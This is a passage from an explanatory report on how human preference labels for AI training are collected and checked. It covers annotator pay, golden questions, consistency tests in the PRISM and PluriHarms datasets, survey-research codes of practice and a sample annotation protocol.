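If fast responses are taken as a sign of strong preference, an annotator who reads only the first line of each reply and clicks will appear to have strong preferences about everything. On the tablets pair, a careful annotator might read for a minute before she realises that A has no warning, and then be certain that B is better. Her preference is strong even though her response is slow, because the decisive evidence came late instead of building up steadily.

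People also read at very different speeds. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators each compared 60 pairs of 450-word stories and rated them on six dimensions. Their median time per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. Reading both stories in 108 seconds would require 500 words a minute, with no time left for the ratings. But one of the faster annotators was a professional reader who kept a steady pace, and excluding their ratings changed the results about as much as excluding those of much slower annotators. Automatically discarding the fastest labels could therefore remove the work of some of the best readers.

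One possible improvement is to show the choice buttons only after the annotator says she has finished reading, and to time reading and choosing separately. This would remove some of the reading time from the measured response time, although people may make up their minds while they read. The method would also need to avoid tight deadlines, which cut off the slow responses that are supposed to identify close calls.

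### What pay rewards

Paying by the item works like a soft deadline. At 50 cents a pair, an annotator earns $30 an hour if she spends one minute on each pair and $10 if she spends three. If she needs the extra two minutes to notice that a response is missing a warning, she gives up the dollar she could have earned by judging two more pairs at the faster pace.

One worker's account suggests that some people respond to such incentives by cheating. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on Outlier, an annotation company. The user said that others tried to cheat the system and then complained about being removed and not paid. The workers who lost their pay might describe the same events as unfair treatment, and one anonymous comment is not enough to establish how common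 either problem is.

A bonus for good work can distort answers too. Wen and colleagues paid people who judged computer programs $9 for a correct judgement made with 100% confidence, $1 for an incorrect one, and $2 for saying "unsure". An evaluator with no idea whether a program worked would therefore earn more by claiming to be certain, which would pay $5 on average. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn readers not to treat the confidence ratings as true probabilities. An annotation project that paid a similar bonus for decisive labels would lose its record of which choices were close.

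### Golden questions

Many projects check annotators with golden questions, which are items with a known answer. Liu and colleagues argue that the answer must be almost certain, or a thoughtful annotator may fail. Golden questions also need to look like the other items, or annotators will try hard only on the checks.

The researchers tested this with 90 people on Prolific, who each chose the safer reply in nine pairs. Two of the pairs were checks, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base payment. For half the participants, the checks were golden questions, on which a reward model's confidence was above 99.99%. For the others, the same two pairs included an instruction such as "Please select Response 1".

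| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven pairs: passed both checks | Failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Explicit instructions | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Golden questions separated the better annotators from the worse ones more clearly than explicit instructions did, but the difference was about four points, or less than a third of one question per person. Everyone was offered the same bonus, so with no comparison group on flat pay, the experiment cannot show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

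"Accuracy" here means agreement with the dataset's existing labels, on pairs where a reward model was also confident. Even some of these pairs were debatable. One user asked how to avoid paying for copyrighted material. The first reply said there was no legal way. The second mentioned public domain works, which are free to use, along with some more doubtful suggestions. An annotator could defend either reply as safer, depending on whether she worried more about false information or about encouraging piracy.

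Using a reward model to choose the checks also risks repeating its mistakes. Suppose earlier annotators missed the danger in answer A, and the reward model learned from them to favour it very confidently. The tablets pair could then become a golden question with A as the right answer, and a nurse who chose B would lose her bonus. Liu and colleagues suggest having experts review the selected questions, which should catch such errors if the experts know the subject.

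### Why checks cannot settle contested judgements

The trouble with checking contested items is partly statistical. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, imagine an annotator who judges a share η of items carefully and flips a coin for the rest. An expert then labels the same items. If a careful annotator chooses A with probability p and the expert does so with probability q, they agree with probability:

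½ + 2η(p − ½)(q − ½)

The table compares an annotator who is always careful with one who is careful 80% of the time. The last column gives the approximate number of checks needed to have an 80% chance of catching the less careful annotator, with a 5% chance of wrongly accusing the careful one.

| Type of pair | Always careful: agreement | Careful on 80%: agreement | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
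| Clear (p and q both 95%) | 90.5% | 82.4% | 100 |
| Close (p and q both 60%) | 52.0% | 51.6% | nearly 100,000 |

Careful and careless annotators look almost the same on close comparisons. For three real preference datasets, the researchers estimate that even an ideal test to tell them apart would need 100 to 500 expert-checked items per annotator. They point out that a company able to afford this could have the experts label the data instead.

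Projects have good reason to use clear items as checks, but passing them shows only that an annotator pays attention and recognises obvious faults. It is weak evidence of how she weighs kindness against bluntness when informed people disagree. If she doesn't know which items are checks, a bonus for passing them also gives her a reason to choose what she thinks the company wants on every pair. This can hide real disagreement when annotators are supposed to represent the public.

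The form of the bonus also matters, because annotators who receive it for reaching a pass mark can reduce their effort until they are just above the mark. The researchers compare each scheme with an ideal one in which the company can observe quality directly. With n checks, the shortfall from this ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for a pass mark and 1/n for pay that rises with each check passed. Quadrupling the checks therefore cuts the shortfall to a little under half with a pass mark and to a quarter with rising pay. These results assume that annotators calculate their best strategy, and they describe how well a company can buy agreement, not how valuable that agreement is.

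*How Humans Help LLMs* also proposes showing annotators some pairs twice to see whether they make the same choice. This check needs no answer key, so it is fairer to annotators with unusual but settled preferences. However, it relies on a model in which careless annotators choose at random. An annotator who saves effort by always picking the longer reply would make the same choice both times and get a perfect score.

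## Consistency checks on released preference data

Some public datasets contain repeated items by accident, because people greet chatbots in the same words and models often give the same reply. Researchers can use these repeats to check whether annotators agree with themselves, without paying for new labels. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (ICML 2026), also titled *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues searched two datasets for repeated and similar items.

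### Four classes of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four classes and match each with a sign that should reveal it:

| Class | What it means | How to detect it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no view | The answer changes when the same item returns later | Discard it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view from whatever stands out | The answer changes when the wording changes but the content doesn't | Improve the question |
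| Measurement artefact | The annotator misunderstands or misreads the task | The answer makes no sense, such as a high score for an obvious failure | Fix the instrument or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view | The answer passes the other checks | Train on it |

An annotator who consistently misreads "helpful" passes all these checks. Suppose she thinks it means emotionally supportive. She will choose answer A, the warm reply about blood pressure tablets, both today and next week, and also when the question asks which reply "assists the user". A colleague who thinks "helpful" means informative will just as reliably choose B, the curt reply with the warning. They seem to have different values, but they may only be interpreting "helpful" differently.

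Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria. They also suggest differential item functioning analysis, a test for items that people in different groups answer differently even when their other answers are similar. This method can miss a misreading that is equally common in every group.

The checks also don't detect ignorance, since an annotator who has never heard of rebound hypertension will choose A every time. Constructed preferences can be just as stable. Passing the checks therefore shows only that a response is stable, which is weaker than showing that it is genuine.

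A response that fails is also hard to interpret. Someone may construct a different preference on a different day, so repeats alone cannot separate constructed preferences from non-attitudes, as Ghafouri and colleagues note in their appendix. Close calls cause a further problem. The Bradley-Terry formula treats choices as partly random, and if some of that randomness occurs within one person, she will not always repeat her choice. An annotator who chooses A with probability p gives the same answer twice with this probability:

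p² + (1 − p)²

If an annotator judges the same pair of responses twice, independently, and picks one of them with probability p each time, her two choices will match 90.5% of the time at p = 95% but only 58% of the time at p = 70%. Ghafouri and colleagues treat agreement near 50% as a likely sign of non-attitudes, although an annotator with a mild but real preference would also agree with herself at close to that rate.

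### PRISM and PluriHarms

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message. The participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a hidden score from 1 to 100. The highest-scoring model stayed in the conversation, and the participant then rated two of its replies at each turn. The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a reply good, because they wanted people's own views.

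For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people in the United States rate 150 requests to an AI from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). A language model had written 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, from innocent to clearly harmful. An algorithm selected the 150 from these, mostly from the middle of the range, where the researchers expected people to disagree.

Both datasets contain scores, but most preference labels are choices between replies. If a person becomes equally more generous to both replies, the scores change but the choice doesn't, so inconsistent scores are only indirect evidence of inconsistent choices. PluriHarms is further removed from preference annotation because its participants judged requests and never saw a reply.

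### How often similar items received different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

Both figures overstate the problem. In PRISM, the researchers matched pairs by prompt, so the replies could differ. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies. About half the inconsistencies were therefore different scores for different replies, which a rating task is meant to produce. Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many of the 683 pairs had identical replies, so the inconsistency rate for true repeats is unknown.

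The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from just seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. In four of the pairs, the researchers judged one prompt more harmful. In their appendix, they count a response to these pairs as consistent if the more harmful prompt scored over 15 points higher. About 106 responses met that standard, yet they make up 44% of the 240 responses counted as inconsistent in the 35.7% figure.

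The appendix also reports that the median annotator's share of inconsistent pairs was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. The PRISM figure can't describe the 683 pairs, because nearly three quarters of those annotators had no inconsistent pair, which would make the median zero. It seems to come from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, which the appendix does not explain. One likely source is PRISM's opening turns, since pairing the different models' replies to each opening message would produce roughly 42,000 pairs, each with identical prompts. If the pool consists mostly of these, the 56.4% mainly measures how often people liked one model's reply more than another's.

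The PluriHarms median also seems to come from a wider pool of pairs. It equals 11 out of 30, which fits a looser matching rule tested in the appendix that gives each person 30 pairs. That rule includes pairs of prompts that differ more in meaning, so some of those gaps are probably legitimate too.

### Forty-four repeats in PRISM

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only inconsistent pairs in which the person, prompt, reply and model were all the same. The remaining 44 pairs differed by an average of 35 points.

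| Class | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | An offer of help in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A reply that merely repeats the user's message | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a statement about people who lead insurrections | 63, 85 |

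The 57% comes from a table that includes only cases where the scores differed, so it doesn't mean that most preference labels are non-attitudes. Anyone who gave the same greeting 80 points twice is missing from the table. Ghafouri and colleagues say they cannot estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent responses.

They also had to infer each case's class from its content, considering the kind of message, the quality of the reply, the pattern of the scores, whether the criteria could conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative and other tasks. The researchers regard this as evidence that their classes are meaningful, but the method partly guaranteed the pattern because they used the kind of message to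 assign the classes.

The classification can also count a careless rating as a missing opinion. One person gave an accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching, an outdoor treasure hunt, 89 points and then 15. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude because they see no quality problem that could explain the gap, but she may have misread the reply once.

Some repeats may have occurred within a single turn. From the second turn on, PRISM participants rated two replies from the same model together, and two replies to a "thank you" can easily be identical. A participant who saw the same text twice might have moved one slider up and the other down just to pick one. To rule this out, researchers would need to check which ratings came from the same turn.

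Even if the classification is right, noisy scores for greetings are unlikely to harm a reward model much. The 14 constructed preferences are more worrying, because a change of wording or layout could shift many annotators' answers to such questions in the same direction.

### The same request in different words

Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the seven PluriHarms pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. On those three pairs, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

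| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm scores | Differences over 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Looking for weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

One person gave the two reactor prompts scores of 100 and 0. That is hard to defend however the prompts are read, but the general result depends on whether the prompts are equivalent, which a single researcher decided. One of the app prompts asks how a security researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the other asks for detailed steps. In a different pair, about self-injury, the researchers expected a lower harm score for the prompt whose writer wanted to avoid the risks. By the same reasoning, the words "without exploiting them" could justify a lower score for the first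 app prompt, so some of the people the researchers classed as inconsistent may have noticed a real difference.

The test also has no baseline, because nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice. If a person's score for an ambiguous request varied between occasions with a standard deviation of 17 points, more than a fifth of her repeat ratings would differ from the first by over 30 points even if the wording stayed the same. A group that rated identical prompts twice would show how much of the 22% and 24% comes from the wording.

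A follow-up survey used two pairs of prompts and found a statistically significant effect of wording for one pair. It had only 15 participants, so it does little to settle the question.

### Consistency and severity

Ghafouri and colleagues next asked whether inconsistent annotators change a dataset's overall judgements. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each person and theme, the researchers then calculated:

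inconsistency ratio = variance of her scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of her scores

Ghafouri and colleagues interpret a ratio well below 1 as a sign of structured or stable preferences, and one near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. Across all annotators, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65. They conclude that treating all annotators equally gives too much influence to permissive, unstable judgements.

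Li and colleagues designed the prompts within each theme to range from benign to harmful, so their scores should differ. Two annotators could rate the same five requests about self-harm, ordered from mildest to most dangerous, and each have a variance of 800 across random sets of their scores.

| Annotator | Scores | Average | Variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges by the topic | 80, 85, 85, 90, 90 | 86 | 14 | 0.02 |
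| Judges each request | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 800 | 1.00 |

The first annotator hardly distinguishes an innocent question from a dangerous one, yet she appears both consistent and severe on this measure. The second annotator's scores track the increase in danger exactly, but they appear little better than random. A mixture of such annotators could produce the reported correlation even if all of them would give the same scores when asked again.

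The limits of the scale may also contribute. On a scale from 0 to 100, scores with an average of m have a variance of at most m(100 − m). This maximum is 2,500 for an average of 50 but only 900 for an average of 90, so severe raters, who give high scores, have less room to vary. Dividing by each person's usual variance corrects for this if the person scores everything high, but not fully if they score only certain themes near the top.

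Ghafouri and colleagues simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five annotators and recording whether a majority gave a prompt more than 50 points. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. According to their appendix, however, 17 labels flipped when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Seventeen of 150 prompts is 11.3%, and the 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts.

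Removing any half of the annotators would flip some labels. If 52 of 100 people consider a prompt harmful, a random 50 of the 100 will have the opposite majority more than a quarter of the time. PluriHarms contains many borderline prompts, so chance could account for a good part of the 17. The researchers report no comparison with removing annotators at random.

These doubts matter because Ghafouri and colleagues propose filtering as one remedy. If the ratio penalises people who distinguish between mild and dangerous requests, filtering on it would remove some of the most careful annotators and make the labels stricter. Anthropic's researchers found a similar risk in dismissing workers with low agreement, who were often the ones handling difficult topics. Filtering on true repeats would avoid this particular fault. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't retrain a reward model, and they say it is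 still unknown whether filtering or weighting would improve one.

### Inattention, noise and averaging

Inattention could also explain the inconsistent scores. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that PluriHarms excluded people who failed attention checks and that the remaining annotators handled unambiguous prompts well.

The Goldman Sachs pair supports them. Almost everyone should score those prompts near zero, so a random click would usually create a large gap. Only 5% of people had a large gap, which suggests that at most about 4% of ratings were random clicks. At that rate, random clicking would produce large gaps for only 3% to 4% of people on the app and reactor pairs, but 22% and 24% had them.

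Skimming is harder to rule out. An annotator who reads only the most striking words can still pass an attention check and recognise a harmless question about a banker's degree. She would make mistakes mainly on prompts whose danger depends on the details, and Ghafouri and colleagues expect the same pattern from constructed preferences. They reply that in PRISM, different kinds of content produced different classes of inconsistency, but this argument is weak because they used the content to choose the classes.

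Unreliable individual labels matter less if their errors average out across annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many errors are instead systematic, because they depend on wording or task design. Their data show both patterns. For the Goldman Sachs and app pairs, the average scores for the two wordings were almost the same, so individual differences largely cancelled. For the reactor pair, the averages differed by 15 points. If the prompts are equivalent, recruiting more annotators would not remove that gap.

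Richer statistical models could handle systematic errors by including a term for each wording or screen. Ghafouri and colleagues are sympathetic to this idea and see behavioural science as a guide to which errors to include. But a model can estimate the effect of wording only if the wording varied and the project recorded which version each annotator saw. If every annotator saw the same screen, the model can't distinguish the screen's effect from a preference they all share.

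The practical success of RLHF is another reason to doubt that the labels are badly flawed. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest three ways RLHF could appear to succeed with flawed labels: the flaws may be harmless in typical use, models may learn sound patterns despite them, or the evaluations may contain the same flaws as the training data. They do not claim to know which explanation is right.

### Differing values between annotators

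The checks so far compare each annotator's answers with their own other answers. Annotators also disagree with one another, and the right response depends on the cause. If they have different values, averaging their answers hides a real conflict, but if they understand the task differently, researchers need to write a better question.

PRISM contains evidence of stable differences in what people want. Participants' preferences differed even when they asked about the same thing. In one group of near-identical prompts, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues also found that no model could satisfy a majority. In the American sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among four.

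However, participants' stated values were not a reliable guide to their ratings. Before the conversations, they rated the importance of attributes such as factuality and creativity. Afterwards, they rated how important the same attributes had been in their choice of a model, and the two sets of answers were only weakly correlated. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the subject of the conversation, the models or the design of the task may have caused this. The correlation would also be weak if people partly construct their preferences when they see the replies.

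In PluriHarms, demographic and psychological traits alone explained 2.3% of the variation in harm scores, rising to 6.9% when Li and colleagues allowed them to interact. Features of the prompts explained 27.3%. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation lies between prompts by design, which limits how much traits could explain.

A person's other ratings were more informative than those traits might suggest. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 either 100 of one person's ratings or the group's average ratings for the same prompts, then had it predict that person's scores for 50 new prompts. Its average error was about 20 points with the person's own ratings and 25 with the group's. If people had answered at random, their earlier answers would not have helped. But part of the gain may come from learning how each person uses the slider, such as a habit of giving high scores, and an error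 of 20 points is still large.

This seems to be evidence against treating all disagreement as noise. It doesn't separate values from consistent misreadings, because an annotator who always interprets "harmful" as "offensive" is as predictable as one with unusual values. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest splitting the variation in labels into an artefact part, estimated from inconsistent answers, and a preference part, estimated from people who are consistent but disagree. Their method would count the misreading of "harmful" as a preference.

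### Unclear priorities

Annotators may also disagree because nobody has told them which principle should take priority when two conflict. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call the freedom to decide this "alignment discretion" and compare it to the discretion of judges. In the tablets pair, for example, reducing a patient's anxiety favours A, while referring him to an expert favours B, so an annotator told only to pick the better reply has to decide which principle matters more.

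To measure discretion, the study applied 21 principles from an earlier project to two public datasets of human choices. For each principle, GPT-4o judged which of two replies followed it better, or whether neither did. A pair counted as a conflict if some principles favoured one reply and some the other. This happened in 15% to 20% of pairs. A pair counted as a consensus if at least one principle favoured a reply and none favoured the other. In the remaining pairs, no principle favoured either reply.

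When there was a consensus among the 21 principles, annotators still chose the other reply in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's harmlessness data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. That word is too strong, because neither dataset was created using these principles and a single principle could be enough for a consensus. The annotators may have had good reasons that the principles did not cover.

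The results also depend on GPT-4o's judgement. When GPT-4o acted as an annotator, it unsurprisingly went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, since it had produced that consensus. On Anthropic's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against it 9% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 16%. Some of the figure for human annotators may therefore reflect disagreement with GPT-4o rather than careless labelling.

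Buyl and colleagues also estimated how annotators rank the principles, using a formula much like Bradley-Terry with principles in place of answers. In Anthropic's harmlessness data, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty ranked high, while being helpful and protecting free speech ranked low. No principle won every time. Because the estimate combines everyone's labels, it can't show whether individual annotators changed their priorities from pair to pair or had settled rankings that differed from each other's. Having the same person label repeated conflicts would help distinguish these two possibilities.

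The annotators' priorities carried over into reward models. Buyl and colleagues trained two reward models on Anthropic's labels and compared how the models and the annotators ranked each pair of principles. One model reversed the annotators' order for 14% of pairs and the other for 21%. This makes it harder to assume that a reward model will ignore whatever influenced the annotators, though it does not prove that labelling errors carry over too.

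### Which values the data contain

A model can learn little about a value that rarely appears in its preference data. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) sorted 6,501 examples from Anthropic's public data into seven categories of value. Seeking information for a specific purpose accounted for 37.0% and wisdom or knowledge for 30.8%. Empathy and helpfulness made up 6.1%, and justice, human rights and animal rights only 3.1%.

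These figures describe what the conversations contain, not which values annotators preferred. The researchers coded both the chosen and the rejected replies, so the man's question about his tablets could count as information seeking whichever reply the annotator chose. The figures are more useful for planning a consistency check. If a project repeats a random 200 items from a dataset like this, only about six will concern justice or rights, too few to show whether annotators have stable views on them.

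Obi and colleagues also found that shared definitions can produce high agreement, as the detailed hate speech guidelines did. After several rounds of discussion and practice, their five coders independently coded the same 200 examples and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85.

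## Codes of practice in other fields and a worked annotation protocol

Annotation projects could plan which items to repeat instead of relying on accidental duplicates, and could test a question before using it thousands of times, but few rules require either. Environmental economists also had few rules for their surveys until an oil spill led to a legal dispute over the surveys' quality.

### The 1993 code for environmental surveys

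After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, economists disagreed about whether contingent valuation, which asks people what they would pay for an environmental improvement, could measure the loss to people who would never visit the coast. Consultants for Exxon gathered evidence that it could not, as Johnston, Boyle and colleagues (2017) recount in *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) responded by appointing an expert panel, which two Nobel laureates chaired, according to Carson, Hanemann and colleagues in *Was the NOAA Panel Correct about Contingent Valuation*.

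The panel's guidelines of 1993 deal closely with how to ask the question. They tell researchers to:

- pretest the questionnaire, and test any photographs separately, because a picture can move people more than the text does;
- ask for a vote for or against a programme at a stated cost, since people find it very hard to name a sum;
- offer a "no answer" option, and find out whether those who choose it are indifferent, need more information, want the decision made some other way, or are bored;
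- ask everyone else why they voted as they did;
- report the exact wording and order of the questions, and archive the data.

The panel also put the burden of proof on the survey's designers. It would judge a survey unreliable if many people refused to take part, if respondents misunderstood the task, or if their answers did not vary adequately with the size of the damage. Economists check the last point with a scope test. People who would pay the same to protect one bay as to protect a whole coastline are probably expressing general goodwill towards nature.

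Johnston and colleagues updated the code with 23 recommendations, which also cover surveys that ask people to choose between options with several attributes. They consider focus groups or one-to-one interviews a necessary part of survey design and suggest a rough minimum of four to six focus groups for most studies. Participants should come from the population the survey is about, and designers should keep the scripts and a record of what they changed. They also advise against undefined terms such as "high" and "low". "Slightly better" and "much better" on an annotation screen are similarly unclear without definitions.

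### Did the code make surveys more accurate?

Johnston and colleagues distinguish three kinds of validity. Content validity depends on whether the researchers used sound procedures. Construct validity depends on whether the answers fit the predictions of theory and earlier studies, for example by passing a scope test. Criterion validity depends on whether the answers match a presumed true value. Johnston and colleagues judge content validity partly by whether a study follows best practice, so following the code improves it almost by definition. That improvement does not mean the answers are closer to the truth.

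On construct validity, Johnston and colleagues consider it largely established that these surveys can detect differences in scope. But they add that economists have drawn opposite conclusions about the method's validity from the same scope test evidence.

Criterion tests are rare because researchers seldom know the true value. In an early example from 1979, Bishop and Heberlein compared what goose hunters said they would accept for their permits with what they accepted in cash. The stated amounts were about 60% too high. Later comparisons with real votes suggest that surveys do not always exaggerate. None of these studies compared surveys that followed the code with similar surveys that ignored it, so they don't show how the code affects accuracy. The code's clearer achievement was to prompt two decades of research into the method's faults.

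In 2014 the American Association for Public Opinion Research launched a Transparency Initiative, whose members agree to disclose their question wording, answer options, recruitment and weighting. Eckman and colleagues report that member firms have outperformed other pollsters, and they interpret openness as a sign of good work. This is more plausible than disclosure alone making the polls accurate, because careful firms have less to fear from joining.

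### Advice from survey research

Eckman and colleagues recommend writing annotation questions that someone with an eighth-grade education (about age 14) can read. They also advise putting definitions in the question itself, because respondents seldom open links or hover over a word for an explanation. OpenAI's form for InstructGPT put extra information behind links or rollovers on three questions. Under this advice, the screen for the two answers about blood pressure tablets would need to show an explanation of rebound hypertension.

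Survey designers also use cognitive interviews, in which they ask a few people to explain how they understood a question and arrived at an answer. They may spend weeks or months drafting and revising until most people understand the words the same way. They then run a small pilot to measure how long people take and how often they answer "don't know".

During the main survey, the software can record paradata, such as the time spent on each screen, the device used and mouse movements. Eckman and colleagues warn that this raises privacy questions. Paradata can also trigger a message asking people who click too quickly to slow down. Such messages worked in web surveys without driving respondents away. When a project releases its data, Eckman and colleagues want it to publish the instructions with their examples and test items, the exact prompts, and information about the labellers.

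Most of this advice comes from experience with surveys. The layout experiments on tweets suggest that some of it also applies to labelling, but Eckman and colleagues knew of no research on whether simpler wording improves labels.

### Standards and laws for data labelling

In April 2025, China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) published a national standard specifically for generative AI data annotation, which took effect that November. SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025) includes preference annotation, which it defines as scoring or ranking different replies to the same prompt. The standard, numbered GB/T 45674, is recommended rather than compulsory.

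The standard requires annotators to pass an exam before they start and to retrain when the rules change substantially. No one may review their own labels. When annotators disagree, an arbitrator makes and records the final decision. If more than 5% of the safety labels in a batch fail inspection, the project must scrap the batch.

Arbitration suits questions with a right answer, such as whether a reply states the wrong dose. When annotators are meant to represent public opinion on warmth in medical advice, arbitration replaces their disagreement with one person's opinion in the training label, even though the dispute remains on record.

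SAMR requires written rules that state the aim, the method and the quality measures, with good and bad examples. It doesn't require anyone to test the wording, randomise the order of replies or offer a "no preference" button. The software must log who did what and when, so a project might be able to reconstruct how long each label took. One of SAMR's examples of preference annotation pairs a full introduction to Beijing with a reply that tells the traveller to visit Nanjing instead. Annotators would choose the same reply whatever the interface, so the example doesn't help them judge replies that are close in quality. The standard also lists personalised language as a fault unless the task calls for it, which could count against the warm answer A before anyone considers its missing warning.

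A 2024 draft of the rules called for at least 30% of fine-tuning labels to concern safety, according to the translation in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The final version recommends at least 3% of all labels. CSET has also translated a companion standard that supports the registration of AI services. According to CSET's translation, companies may use the two standards together, which could give the annotation rules more influence than their voluntary status suggests.

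Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers data governance for high-risk systems, includes annotation and labelling among the operations that developers must manage once its duties apply. It also requires them to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. This is close to requiring a stated purpose, but the article does not prescribe how to word or test a question, and an ordinary chatbot may fall outside the high-risk category. ISO/IEC 5259-4, a voluntary international standard, sets out a process for managing data quality in machine learning, including labelling, but it is not a guide to writing questions.

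In *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) compare four earlier documentation schemes with their own, DataRubrics, and find that only one of the four covers the guidelines given to annotators. DataRubrics records who labelled the data and whether they had instructions, scoring rubrics and examples. Each entry requires a reason and a reference to the relevant part of the paper.

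That is a useful minimum, but the two screens in the tablets example would have identical entries if both came with the same general guidelines, even though they produced opposite winners. Even simple entries can be hard to get right. When Winata and colleagues rechecked 100 human entries that had already passed a quality check, 26% were wrong.

The codes with the most guidance on how to ask a question come from environmental economics and survey research, while the rules written for AI data mainly cover who does the work and what records they keep.

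### Preparing the question about the tablets

Suppose a developer plans 10,000 comparisons of replies to questions about medicines. In each pair, as with answers A and B, one reply is warmer but only the other contains an important warning. The developer's protocol can combine the aims of the 1999 building code with the methods above.

The developer first states in writing that the purpose is to learn which reply informed adults would want a patient to receive. This is a design purpose, and annotators provide evidence about a community's views, which is one of Coyne's roles for annotators. Later choices depend on this step, although it is supported by a strong argument and not by any experiment.

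Next, the developer asks people who take such medicines what matters in a reply. Four to six focus groups would match Johnston and colleagues' minimum. Participants write their own lists before they see anyone else's. They might say that a reply should tell them what to do tonight, or that it shouldn't make them feel foolish for asking. Carlson and Bond provide fairly good evidence that a list of attributes protects choices from irrelevant influences, though their participants were students choosing backpacks and hotels.

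Clinicians then supply the facts in a note. For the tablets, they might write, "Stopping some blood pressure tablets suddenly can push pressure above its level before treatment. Some people can stop safely with a doctor's help." They do not say which reply is better. A second clinician checks the note without seeing the replies. The evidence for using fact notes is indirect. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors in confident replies, but their study did not test fact notes.

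The first draft of the question is "Which reply would leave this patient better off?" An interviewer asks ten people from the annotator pool to explain it in their own words. If one person in five takes "better off" to mean "less worried tonight", ten interviews have an 89% chance of including at least one person who reads it that way. A pilot of 200 comparisons then checks the timing and the buttons. Survey researchers have relied on this kind of testing for decades, but its effect on preference labels is largely unmeasured.

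### Collecting the labels

The software randomises the position of the two replies and the order of the pairs. There is good evidence that both can influence judgements. People in *PRISM-X* favoured the last reply, and annotators judged tweets differently after seeing more hateful ones.

The developer also randomly assigns each annotator one of two questions that fit the purpose equally well. Half see "Which reply would leave this patient better off?" and half see "Which reply would you want a relative in this situation to receive?" Each annotator sees only one version because a question can influence the answers that follow it. Each of the 5,000 pairs gets one label under each wording, so any gap between the two sets of labels shows how much the result depends on the wording. The evidence that wording matters is uneven. In the driving game, a new question moved choices towards one rule but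 not another.

Annotators who have no preference can press "equally good", "neither is acceptable" or "I can't judge this". The evidence for such buttons is mixed, since few labellers used "don't know" in the tweet experiment. The developer follows the NOAA panel in asking for reasons, but does so for a random tenth of all answers, so that annotators don't face more work for choosing one button over another.

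On a later day, the same annotators repeat 500 randomly chosen comparisons on identical screens. This test gives sound evidence of instability, but it does not detect misreadings that an annotator makes both times.

The software times the note, the replies and the choice separately. At 240 words a minute, two replies totaling 190 words take about 48 seconds to read. If a label arrives much sooner, such as after four seconds, the developer flags it for review instead of deleting it automatically. The MultiPref data showed that response times are weak evidence of how strong a preference is. The project doesn't record mouse movements, because it has no use for them that would justify the intrusion.

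### What 10,000 comparisons can detect

If annotators reverse their choice on 20% of the 500 repeats, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 500) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

The true rate probably lies between 16.5% and 23.5%. A rate of 20% isn't necessarily alarming, because the developer would see that rate if every annotator had an 89% chance of picking her favoured reply on each occasion.

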